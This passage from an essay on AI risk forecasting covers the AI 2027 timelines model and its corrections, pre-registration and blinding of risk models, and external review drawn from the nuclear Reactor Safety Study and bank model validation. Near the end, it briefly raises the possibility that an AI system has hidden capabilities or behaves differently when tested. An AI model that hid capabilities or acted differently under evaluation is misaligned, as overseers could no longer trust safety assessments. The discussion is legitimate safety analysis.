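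With the bug fixed as well, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called this a substantial change that still left a serious chance of the earlier date, and both points are correct. A government deciding how urgently to prepare might well act the same at 30% as at 55%, but someone who had quoted 2027 as the model's central forecast was now off by more than two years.

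They defended their curve and said they should have given it more than 45% of the weight. Their main argument was that a time horizon measures tasks by how long humans take, so an AI system that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If researchers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They also argued that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can do a one-year project may need to learn little more to do a two-year one.

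This is a good argument that the trend eventually bends upward, but a much weaker one for a bend that starts at 15 minutes and makes each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the last. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial only at horizons of weeks or months, and when he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings, the curve looked too steep at short horizons. The group kept the curve because they hadn't found a better one that was equally simple.

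The forecasters also had an answer to the nanosecond test. They said anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because less capable systems improve more slowly on this curve. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, they take about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and growing from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. So the absurd result comes from changing one input while leaving a related one alone. But the code treated the two as separate inputs and didn't warn users that they were related.

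The forecasters later found another bug in the graph, which had made the curve steeper in 2025 than they intended. They apologized but argued that they had understated their case, because the model's central run showed lower time horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so the new AI systems would have looked further ahead of it. They may be right about the direction of the error. Still, people who believed they were watching the model's prediction come true were comparing the data with a different curve.

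The deepest disagreement was about whether to publish such a model at all. Titotal wants models to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good record with data before anyone bases decisions on them, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid guessing about AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI will change the profession, even if they never write down a probability. The project thinks intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This argument is convincing for readers who treat the model as one input among several, but less so for the much larger audience that saw only a graph and a date.

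They also pointed out that such corrections are normal, citing Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI speeding up its own development that had inspired parts of theirs. They reported that some of its key inputs were far off and that fixing them moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030. In the documentation of their next model, they attribute the same shift to new data showing that computing power and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. These explanations describe different kinds of failure, because a reviewer might have caught a mistaken input in advance but couldn't have checked the forecast against data that didn't exist yet.

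### Why hundreds of readers missed the errors

According to titotal, AI 2027's authors said that hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed it before publication. Yet one person working in their spare time found the strange results of running the model backward, and another found an omission that changed the forecast by more than a year.

The research bug was in the code, and the written description fitted both the right formula and the wrong one, so reading more carefully wouldn't have helped much. Someone found it by running the model backward, which Lifland and his colleagues hadn't tried. They admit that they would have noticed the bug if they had. Lifland had planned to replace the rough graph with a real run of the model, but they were working to a deadline and he ran out of time.

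Many reviewers probably also concentrated on the story, the part most people would read. The scientist Gary Marcus, for example, received the whole website but said he had read only a little of it. When a draft goes to hundreds of people, each can easily assume that someone else is checking the appendix.

Critique bounties are a cheap way to fill this gap. The two payments totaled $1,000, a tenth of what SaferAI spent on a human panel for one cyberattack scenario, and the work they rewarded moved the median by more than two years. But the money probably didn't cause titotal's review. Titotal was content to ignore the forecast until it kept spreading, including in a video with millions of views, so the same bug might have remained in a model with a hundredth of the audience.

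A bounty also lets the authors decide which criticisms deserve payment. This worked well here because the AI Futures Project paid a critic who had called its work shoddy, and Lifland read the critique before publication and pointed out factual errors. An organization with more to lose could pay only for small corrections.

### The successor

At the end of December 2025, the group replaced both methods with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when there will be an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding work, and then forecasts the later steps to superintelligence. It no longer uses RE-Bench. It still extends METR's trend, but ties it to "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in software. A website lets anyone change the inputs and see the result, so readers can repeat titotal's experiments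 without understanding the code.

With Lifland's central inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 on the old model's faster curve. The group attributes about two years of this five-year delay to a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. About half of that reduction came from the bug and half from a more cautious formula. Three other changes each added roughly a year: new input estimates, mostly about the time horizon; slower growth in computing power and staff; and treating the computing power used for experiments as a limit on research.

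Only a small part of this came from new evidence about AI. The group says improvements to the model changed its views more than anything that had happened since April. That is a strong argument for reviewing a model's structure. People had nine months to do so while they waited for data.

Forecasters still adjust the answer after the model has run. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model, from the end of 2028 to 2030, and thought later events had supported it. This is a sensible use of experience, and a reader can undo it, just as they can undo the point or two that Carlsmith added to his 5%.

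Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened the range in both directions. He wrote that his intuition pointed to earlier dates than the model did, but that he mostly went with the model. He also had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates. Readers can't check that information or tell how much it affected his final answer.

### The forecast moves back toward 2027

The forecast dates then started to move earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's to mid 2030. Both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time after METR's newer measurements showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of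 four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier. It's a judgment about a single AI system, but the group listed it with the other reasons, so readers who were less impressed can identify it.

By August the group had become less confident in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that the forecast depends heavily on whether the trend is faster than exponential, and that people disagree strongly about this. Titotal had made much the same criticism 14 months earlier.

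They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the excess over 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. An uplift threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the current uplift is harder to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had estimated about 4 in a survey.

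In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. The update offers some possible explanations for why the model was wrong but reaches no firm conclusion.

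They also re-ran the model and kept only the simulations that matched the new evidence. In those simulations, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

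Filtering is a reasonable way to use surprising data quickly, but it keeps the model structure that made the data surprising. If progress sped up for a reason the model doesn't include, the surviving simulations match the speed for the wrong reason, and the dates they predict for later events may be wrong. A partial check that also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 produced later dates.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Their model treats this as the next milestone after automating AI research. People who expect slower progress often think that AI will first need data from other fields, which may take a long time to collect. METR's evidence is only about AI research, so it can't settle that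 dispute. Tadepalli's criticism is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on doubting METR's findings, which Tadepalli had largely confirmed in an earlier post.

The 2025 corrections were still justified. The first model gave an early date partly because a bug overstated how much AI would help with research. If AI has since turned out to help more than the corrected model predicted, the bug happened to offset an underestimate, and someone who trusted the first version would have been closer on the date without a good reason for it.

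### Valuing a delay in days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

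He also considered waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI system to help build the next one. The table shows the median delays he reports for a rule that applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

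The difference between runs of the same model with and without a policy can be more reliable than either run's date, because errors in the overall date may partly cancel. This could make a forecast in days reasonable even though the model's dates had moved by years. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer waiting period are medians of wide distributions.

The comparison between policies still depends on the model's structure. Until August 2026 the model didn't simulate individual training runs, so it couldn't represent postponing one. The group added them partly to study such policies. The model's assumption about how much researchers can achieve while they wait now determines whether a six-week delay sets progress back by days or weeks. A company choosing between a delay and a waiting period would need to examine that assumption first.

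## Fixing the model before estimating its inputs

Analysts who can see a model's result while they are still building the model can steer that result without meaning to. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the example of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's measurement was slightly too low, and later physicists' results crept up toward the right value over years. According to Feynman, physicists looked harder for mistakes when their figure was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

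Risk modelers have much more freedom than Millikan's successors did. In an invented example, experts have estimated the inputs to a cyberattack model, and the analyst still has four choices to make:

- Combining the experts' answers by their mean instead of their median doubles the total.
- Fitting triangular curves to the ranges instead of PERT curves adds 40%.
- Linking the number of attackers to their chance of success, instead of treating the two as independent, adds 25%.
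- Counting victims' lost business as well as their repair costs adds 50%.

Every option is defensible, and four two-way choices give 2⁴ = 16 models. The table shows the expected yearly damage from each, in millions of dollars.

| | Independent, repairs only | Linked, repairs only | Independent, all losses | Linked, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, PERT | 20 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Median, triangular | 28 | 35 | 42 | 52.5 |
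| Mean, PERT | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Mean, triangular | 56 | 70 | 84 | 105 |

Suppose an analyst who thinks AI is very dangerous first gets $28 million. That looks low, so the analyst checks how the answers were pooled, notices that the median ignores how extreme the highest answers are, and switches to the mean. The result is now $56 million, which looks right to the analyst, who stops checking. An analyst who expected little danger would have published the $28 million. Neither analyst has been dishonest, and each can defend every choice in the model, but readers see only one of the 16 results.

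Pre-specification removes most of this freedom because analysts set and date the model's structure and rules before anyone estimates its inputs or sees its results.

### A dated plan and a log of changes

The plan, usually called a protocol, goes on a public registry that stamps the date, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. For a risk model it should settle at least five things:

- the outcome, including its units, period and place, such as damage in dollars to American companies in 2027
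- the structure, meaning the steps or variables and how they combine
- the data and experts that will supply each input
- the pooling rule, including what to do with answers that look like mistakes
- the sensitivity tests that the authors will publish whatever they show

Modelers should also write down what they already know about the inputs. Medical researchers may also know something about their data in advance when they analyze records that others have already studied. *Transparency in epidemiological analyses of cohort data* gives a worked example using a Norwegian study of families, in which the researchers register their analysis before opening the data and disclose what they know about it from earlier work. Most AI risk modelers would have a lot to disclose, since they have usually read one another's estimates.

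A vague plan leaves the most important choices open. *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* examined 35 registered plans for studies that pool the results of earlier research, which is the step where the invented analyst went wrong. Only 10 explained how to handle papers that report several effects, and 20 explained how to check for unpublished results.

When authors depart from the plan, they record the change in a log. A useful entry explains what changed, when, why, and whether anyone had seen the results by then. *Effects of Adding a Structured Exercise Programme to Ergonomics Training*, a 2026 trial with women dairy farmers, gives a good example. The researchers dropped a questionnaire before collecting any data, so the results can't have influenced that decision. After collecting the data, they chose a single main outcome, although they had registered four others as joint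 main outcomes. They label that choice as made after the fact, so readers can discount it.

### Hiding the total

Physicists often go further and hide the answer from themselves. The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the true value secret in an envelope. The team could build and test the whole analysis, but couldn't compare the result with theory or with an earlier experiment. In February 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished, the team opened the envelope and calculated the real answer.

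A risk modeler could copy this by asking a colleague to multiply every total by a secret number before showing it. The modeler could still see that a change to the code had doubled the total, which helps in finding bugs, but couldn't tell whether it had gone from $20 million to $40 million or from $200 million to $400 million. The real inputs would have to stay hidden too, because the modeler could multiply the four of them to get the real total. So the modeler would build the model with made-up inputs while someone else collected the real ones.

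The people who estimate the inputs should not see the total. Someone who estimates all six of Carlsmith's premises can multiply them mentally and adjust the last one to get a comfortable answer. Giving each premise to a different panel prevents this, but it costs more and loses information, because nobody can then tell whether people who are pessimistic about one premise are also pessimistic about the others.

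### Running every version

Analysts can also run all 16 models and publish every result. The psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues named this method multiverse analysis in 2016. They applied it to a study of whether women's menstrual cycles affect their religious and political views, and found that the result depended heavily on choices such as which days to count as fertile.

In the invented example, half of the models estimate at least $50 million in damage. That includes seven of the eight that use the mean but only one of the eight that use the median, so two people who disagree about whether damage will reach $50 million are mostly disagreeing about how to pool the experts' estimates. Studies in which many teams analyze the same data also reveal this kind of spread, but they take far more work.

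The share of versions above a limit is not a probability, because the versions aren't equally good and the analyst decides which ones count as defensible. Ten two-way choices would give 1,024 versions, which a computer can run quickly if they differ only in pooling or curves. But a version with different steps needs new estimates from the experts, so a multiverse analysis of an AI risk model will usually cover the model's arithmetic much better than its structure.

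### What registration did for medical trials

Medicine has the most experience with registered plans. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Researchers registered none of the trials before publication until 2000, and all of them from then on.

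| Trials published | Number | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000, unregistered | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later, registered | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, not far from the old rate.

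Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become much more involved in running trials. Of the 25 trials on their list, 18 began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so investigators could register those only after the work had started. The comparison is still striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing a plan in advance.

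Other evidence is mixed. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook collected 15,992 test results from economics experiments and looked for signs of p-hacking, or trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A modeler who registers only a title and an outcome probably gains very little.

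### How often researchers follow their plans

Many researchers depart from the plans they register. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 psychology studies with a leading journal's preregistration badge. Only two followed their plans completely. One of the others disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. Systematic reviews in medicine can follow their plans much more closely. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found departures in 29 of 129 registered reviews of light therapy, and only six of those were major.

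Journals don't reliably catch departures from a trial's plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks against their earlier plans. They found that 58 had misreported their outcomes, and that together the trials had added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58. The journals published 23, and two of the five rejected every letter.

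Registration works only if someone compares the registered plan with the result, and a journal that has promised to do this may not. AI risk models mostly appear on websites and as reports, so there is usually no journal editor to complain to if the comparison isn't made. A group that registers a model should name someone to make the comparison and publish it with the estimate.

### How close AI risk models have come

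AI risk modelers don't seem to have adopted registered protocols yet. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe a six-step method in which modelers choose the scenarios and build the structure in the first two steps, then estimate the inputs, which is the right order. But the method doesn't include registering the structure, and the team developed it by building cyber models repeatedly, so they had presumably seen early results when they settled the later versions. Now that the method is public, it can serve as a partial protocol for anyone who applies it to a new risk, because readers will be able to see departures from it.

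GovAI's worm survey used a form of blinding by withholding the authors' own estimates from respondents. But it let respondents correct the totals calculated from their answers, which helps catch mistakes but is the opposite of hiding the total. Either group may have had a dated plan, but readers can't use one until they can compare it with the result.

The AI Futures Project has come closest to blind estimation. Its August 2026 update forecasts the date of an automated coder with three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. The authors wrote that they did their best not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Eli Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. They also admitted that they might still have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

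This candor matters because Daniel Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when the three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without doing the math in his head, but the agreement is weaker evidence because he wasn't really blind to the result. He had already published a forecast based mainly on time horizons, so he knew roughly what date the two new methods would have to match. Each method also needs a guess about the level that corresponds to full automation, and it's hard to guess how much revenue an AI company will have at that point without thinking about when it will happen.

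The simplified uplift model is small enough for a multiverse analysis. Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The update contains an alternative for each: a current uplift of 4 from the staff survey, a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the trend in Anthropic's surveys, and a final uplift of 32 from the full model. The table shows the months until full automation for all eight combinations.

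| Current uplift | Doubling time | Final uplift of 20 | Final uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | 17 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 | 12 |

Counting from August 2026, the dates run from May 2027 to September 2028. Kokotajlo's combination gives the second latest, about May 2028, so he was clearly not picking numbers to make AI look imminent. He also had reasons for his numbers, including a suspicion that Anthropic's employees overestimate their own speedup. But the result matches his published forecast, which had been mid 2028 since April. The match could easily be a coincidence, or a sign that he knows the subject well. An unconscious pull toward his existing view would produce the same match, and only an estimate made by someone who couldn't see the date would distinguish that pull from the other explanations.

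The same update shows why a protocol should define the outcome. The group had never settled whether it was forecasting when AI milestones will actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development. Its documentation implied the first, but some forecasters assumed the second, so readers were comparing answers to different questions. The group has now chosen the second and edited the documentation.

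### Grading AI 2027

Nobody registered *AI 2027* as a protocol, but Kokotajlo and colleagues dated it April 3, 2025, and tried to make it "as concrete and quantitative as possible", so anyone can check its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own predictions that February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to roughly 70% to 90%.

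This is one of the few real tests that any AI forecast has had, and the scenario did fairly well. The grade itself depends on several choices, however, and the graders made them after the results were in:

| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to average, in February | Categories of prediction: 58% to 66% | Single predictions: 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| Which curve counts as the prediction for time horizons | The model's own: 104% | The faulty graph on the website: 66% |

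The AI Futures Project averages by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central to AI progress. This method is reasonable, and it gave the less flattering grade, so deliberate favoritism is unlikely. The time horizon row is more awkward because the same measurements are either exactly on pace or a third too slow, and choosing between these results requires deciding, a year later, what the forecast was.

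Between February and August the group also dropped some older predictions. One was AI 2027's prediction of an 85% score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best system got 74.5%. Removing a bad miss raises the average, but the group also removed some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new selection. The worst result was for public attention to AI, measured by a survey that showed no increase. The group now wonders whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. It may be right, but questioning only the measures that went badly makes the overall grade too generous.

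Coding uplift also scored poorly, for a reason that has little to do with the speed of progress. In a comment on the grading, the AI Futures Project explained that its 2025 estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers had been too high because an important METR study had not yet come out. Uplift then grew substantially during the year, but only to about that original estimate. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, which hasn't happened, and a speed multiplier can't capture this kind of miss.

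Outsiders reached different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027 instead overestimated it. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later, so progress was ahead of the scenario on that measure.

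Graders could also set their own rules in advance. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. If the AI Futures Project did this for the predictions in AI 2027 that are still open, readers would have less reason to suspect it of choosing measures to suit the outcome.

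### When the fixed structure is wrong

AI changes so fast that a model fixed in advance may be out of date before anyone has finished estimating its inputs. There is also no consensus on which model structure suits which AI risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, who list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other options. A group that had registered the first AI 2027 timelines model in April 2025 and refused to change it would still be using a formula with a bug.

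This is a strong objection to fixing a model forever, but a protocol only has to bind one version. The authors can date a version, run it, publish the result and then change the next one freely. If they also run the old version with the new inputs, readers can see how much of the change in the result came from new evidence and how much from the new structure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* calls it a common misconception that registration traps researchers in their early decisions. Departures from a plan often improve a study, provided the authors report them.

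The AI Futures Project already does part of this. It keeps each forecaster's inputs online under the date they were set and explains the main changes in every update. Because the August inputs had not been overwritten, Lifland and colleagues could work out in November how unlikely their August forecasts had made the speedup implied by METR's figures.

If a model is revised often, its modelers can dismiss every failed prediction as the product of an old version. To prevent this, they have to keep scoring old versions after replacing them. It would also help to keep some parts of the model unchanged for longer than others. A new AI system may well require new attack steps or a different forecasting curve, but it doesn't justify switching from the median to the mean.

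## Formal challenge by outside reviewers

A registered protocol stops modelers from quietly changing a risk model after they see its result, but they can still faithfully follow a bad protocol. Someone who didn't build the model is more likely to notice the protocol's flaws. In structured challenge, named reviewers have the task of finding faults in a model, and the access and standing to do it. They put their findings in writing, and the modelers must answer them.

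In ordinary comment, nobody has to read the whole document, and the authors decide which remarks to answer. The IPCC kept the glacier date after Japan questioned it, and titotal's critique of AI 2027 led to corrections only because the forecasters chose to make them. The clearest comparison comes from nuclear power, where one risk model went through ordinary comment in 1974 and a formal challenge in 1977.

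### The Reactor Safety Study

The model was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). According to a history by the commission (NRC), the study took three years and cost $3 million. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, directed it with a member of the NRC's staff. The draft drew more than 1,800 pages of comments. The NRC published the final version with a press release claiming that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

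Critics attacked the numbers and how the team had handled comments. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some of the seven members had criticized the study, some had defended it, and others had not been involved. Under its charter, the group had to establish what the study had achieved, judge the comments and the replies to them, and advise on whether the NRC should use such methods.

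The group studied the report and took testimony for a year. Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence the group. But it was not fully independent, because one member, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before the group reported.

### What the Lewis review found

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the study they reviewed were too high or too low. They were certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small, but they had no time to work out a better figure.

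Their best example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The Rasmussen team needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries, so three independent rods would all fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

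√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. The team had no good reason to prefer one average to the other, and the lower bound was absurdly low. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". *'Dissolving' AI Risk* makes the same choice of average in reducing an 18.7% risk to 1.6%.

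NRC staff later estimated the chance of a shutdown failure from operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, one shutdown system had failed, during a test at a German plant. Allowing for monthly tests, they put the chance of failure when needed at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. The study's error was serious, but much smaller than the arbitrary rod calculation would suggest.

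Some of the study's mistakes made nuclear power look more dangerous. The team sorted releases of radioactivity into categories by size, then added to each category a tenth of the probability of its neighbors. For a category with a very low probability of its own, this addition made up almost the whole figure. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk. Opponents of nuclear power had little reason to look for errors that overstated its risk, which is a good argument for putting people with different views on a review panel.

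The team had also examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100 without estimating the uncertainty this added. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study concluded. None of them had professional expertise in human error, another major influence on the risk, so they relied heavily on advice from others.

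The reviewers found the text "inscrutable". The report was nearly a foot thick, and they compared tracing a calculation from the main report through the appendices to looking for the verb in a German sentence. About 30 pages appeared twice, word for word, and an appendix referred readers to both copies without saying they were identical. These problems go beyond style, because reviewers can't check a calculation they can't follow.

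The team's replies to earlier comments were often poor. Several critics had asked it to label the deaths in its summary charts "early fatalities", since the charts left out later deaths from cancer, but it didn't make the change. Others worried about contaminated groundwater, and the team answered that strontium levels in a fairly small river would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got a level ten times the limit. Another reviewer told them that 34 of the 45 faults his company had found in the draft were still in the final version.

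The study received comments from anyone, on any subject, and the useful ones were hard to find. Most of the people able to check the work worked for the reactor industry, which probably made some of them reluctant to criticize the study. AI has a similar problem, since many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them.

Lewis and colleagues still praised the method as a substantial advance. It had revealed that a problem with one type of valve contributed most to meltdown risk in one of the two reactors, and the industry had already dealt with that problem wherever it applied. They trusted the study's ranking of accidents much more than its totals. They also complained that the NRC had done too little about three causes the study ranked as important: small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation, and human error.

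### The regulator's answer

The NRC replied four months later with a policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It accepted the Lewis review's findings, withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary, and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. From then on, it would send out copies of the study only with the review and the policy statement attached.

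The NRC also told its staff that they could use the numbers to compare one accident or design with another, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision. Staff also had to look for past decisions that had relied on the study, so that the commissioners could judge whether the reliance was justified. Critics had already made many of the same points, but the 1,800 pages of comments had led to nothing like this. The review group had more effect largely because the NRC had asked for its advice and Congress was waiting for the answer.

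*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the electric power industry's research institute, disputes the verdict. It argues that the study was too optimistic by at most a factor of four and was probably too pessimistic. But Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty and had no reason to think it had overstated or understated the risk itself.

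Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators misread what was happening. The accident combined all three causes that Lewis and colleagues had said the NRC was neglecting, though a single accident can't show whether the study's total was right. Their warning about those causes was the review's most useful advice, and people who remembered the review only as an attack on the study had missed it. When the NRC published a draft of the study's successor in 1989, it asked for a peer review.

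### Effective challenge in banks

Banks also rely on risk models, and American regulators have asked them to organize internal criticism of those models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, with "effective challenge" as its guiding principle. The guidance defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed.

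According to the guidance, effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving it. They also need the technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority and support from senior managers that the developers have to act on their findings. An outside critic like titotal is independent and skilled but can't make developers act. A junior employee in a bank's review team may have formal authority without being independent.

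In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a flawed new way to measure how much one of the bank's investment units might lose. One of the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the measured volatility. The unit lost about $6 billion that year, though mostly for other reasons. The bank's own investigation found that the unit had pressed for quick approval, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook problems. The bank had the kind of review that the guidance called for, but the reviewers did not have enough influence to resist the unit's pressure.

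### Appointed critics and sincere ones

An organization without a real critic can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the model regardless of their own view. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But the method backfired in some of the experiments that Artner and colleagues reviewed.

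Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really held a minority view than when one member only played the part. A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied managers and other employees who had to choose what to read before making a decision. People tend to pick material that supports the choice they already favor, and real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

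These experiments used short exercises, and none tested whether critics can improve a probability, so they are only indirect evidence about risk models. But they suggest that a panel should include people who already doubt the estimate, ideally some who think it is too high and some who think it is too low. Lewis's group did this, and one of its members, the physicist Frank von Hippel, recorded his doubts in footnotes to its report. A summary limited to what all seven members agreed on would have omitted those doubts.

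### METR's review of a rating of "low"

In AI, the reviews closest to this model concern safety reports that companies write about their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, and one section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. That rating is a judgment in words, not a computed probability, so a review of it is not a review of a numerical risk model.

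Reviewers can still examine the structure of the rating, which rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Of the four arguments for the misalignment claim, two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely", so the claim is stronger than the conclusion of any single argument for it.

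This can be reasonable if the arguments are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of such misalignment, and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 3%. If all four depended on the same assumption, such as that the system behaves the same when people test it, they might be worth little more than one argument, leaving the chance at about 18%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who moves from four moderate claims to a strong one has to judge how independent the four are.

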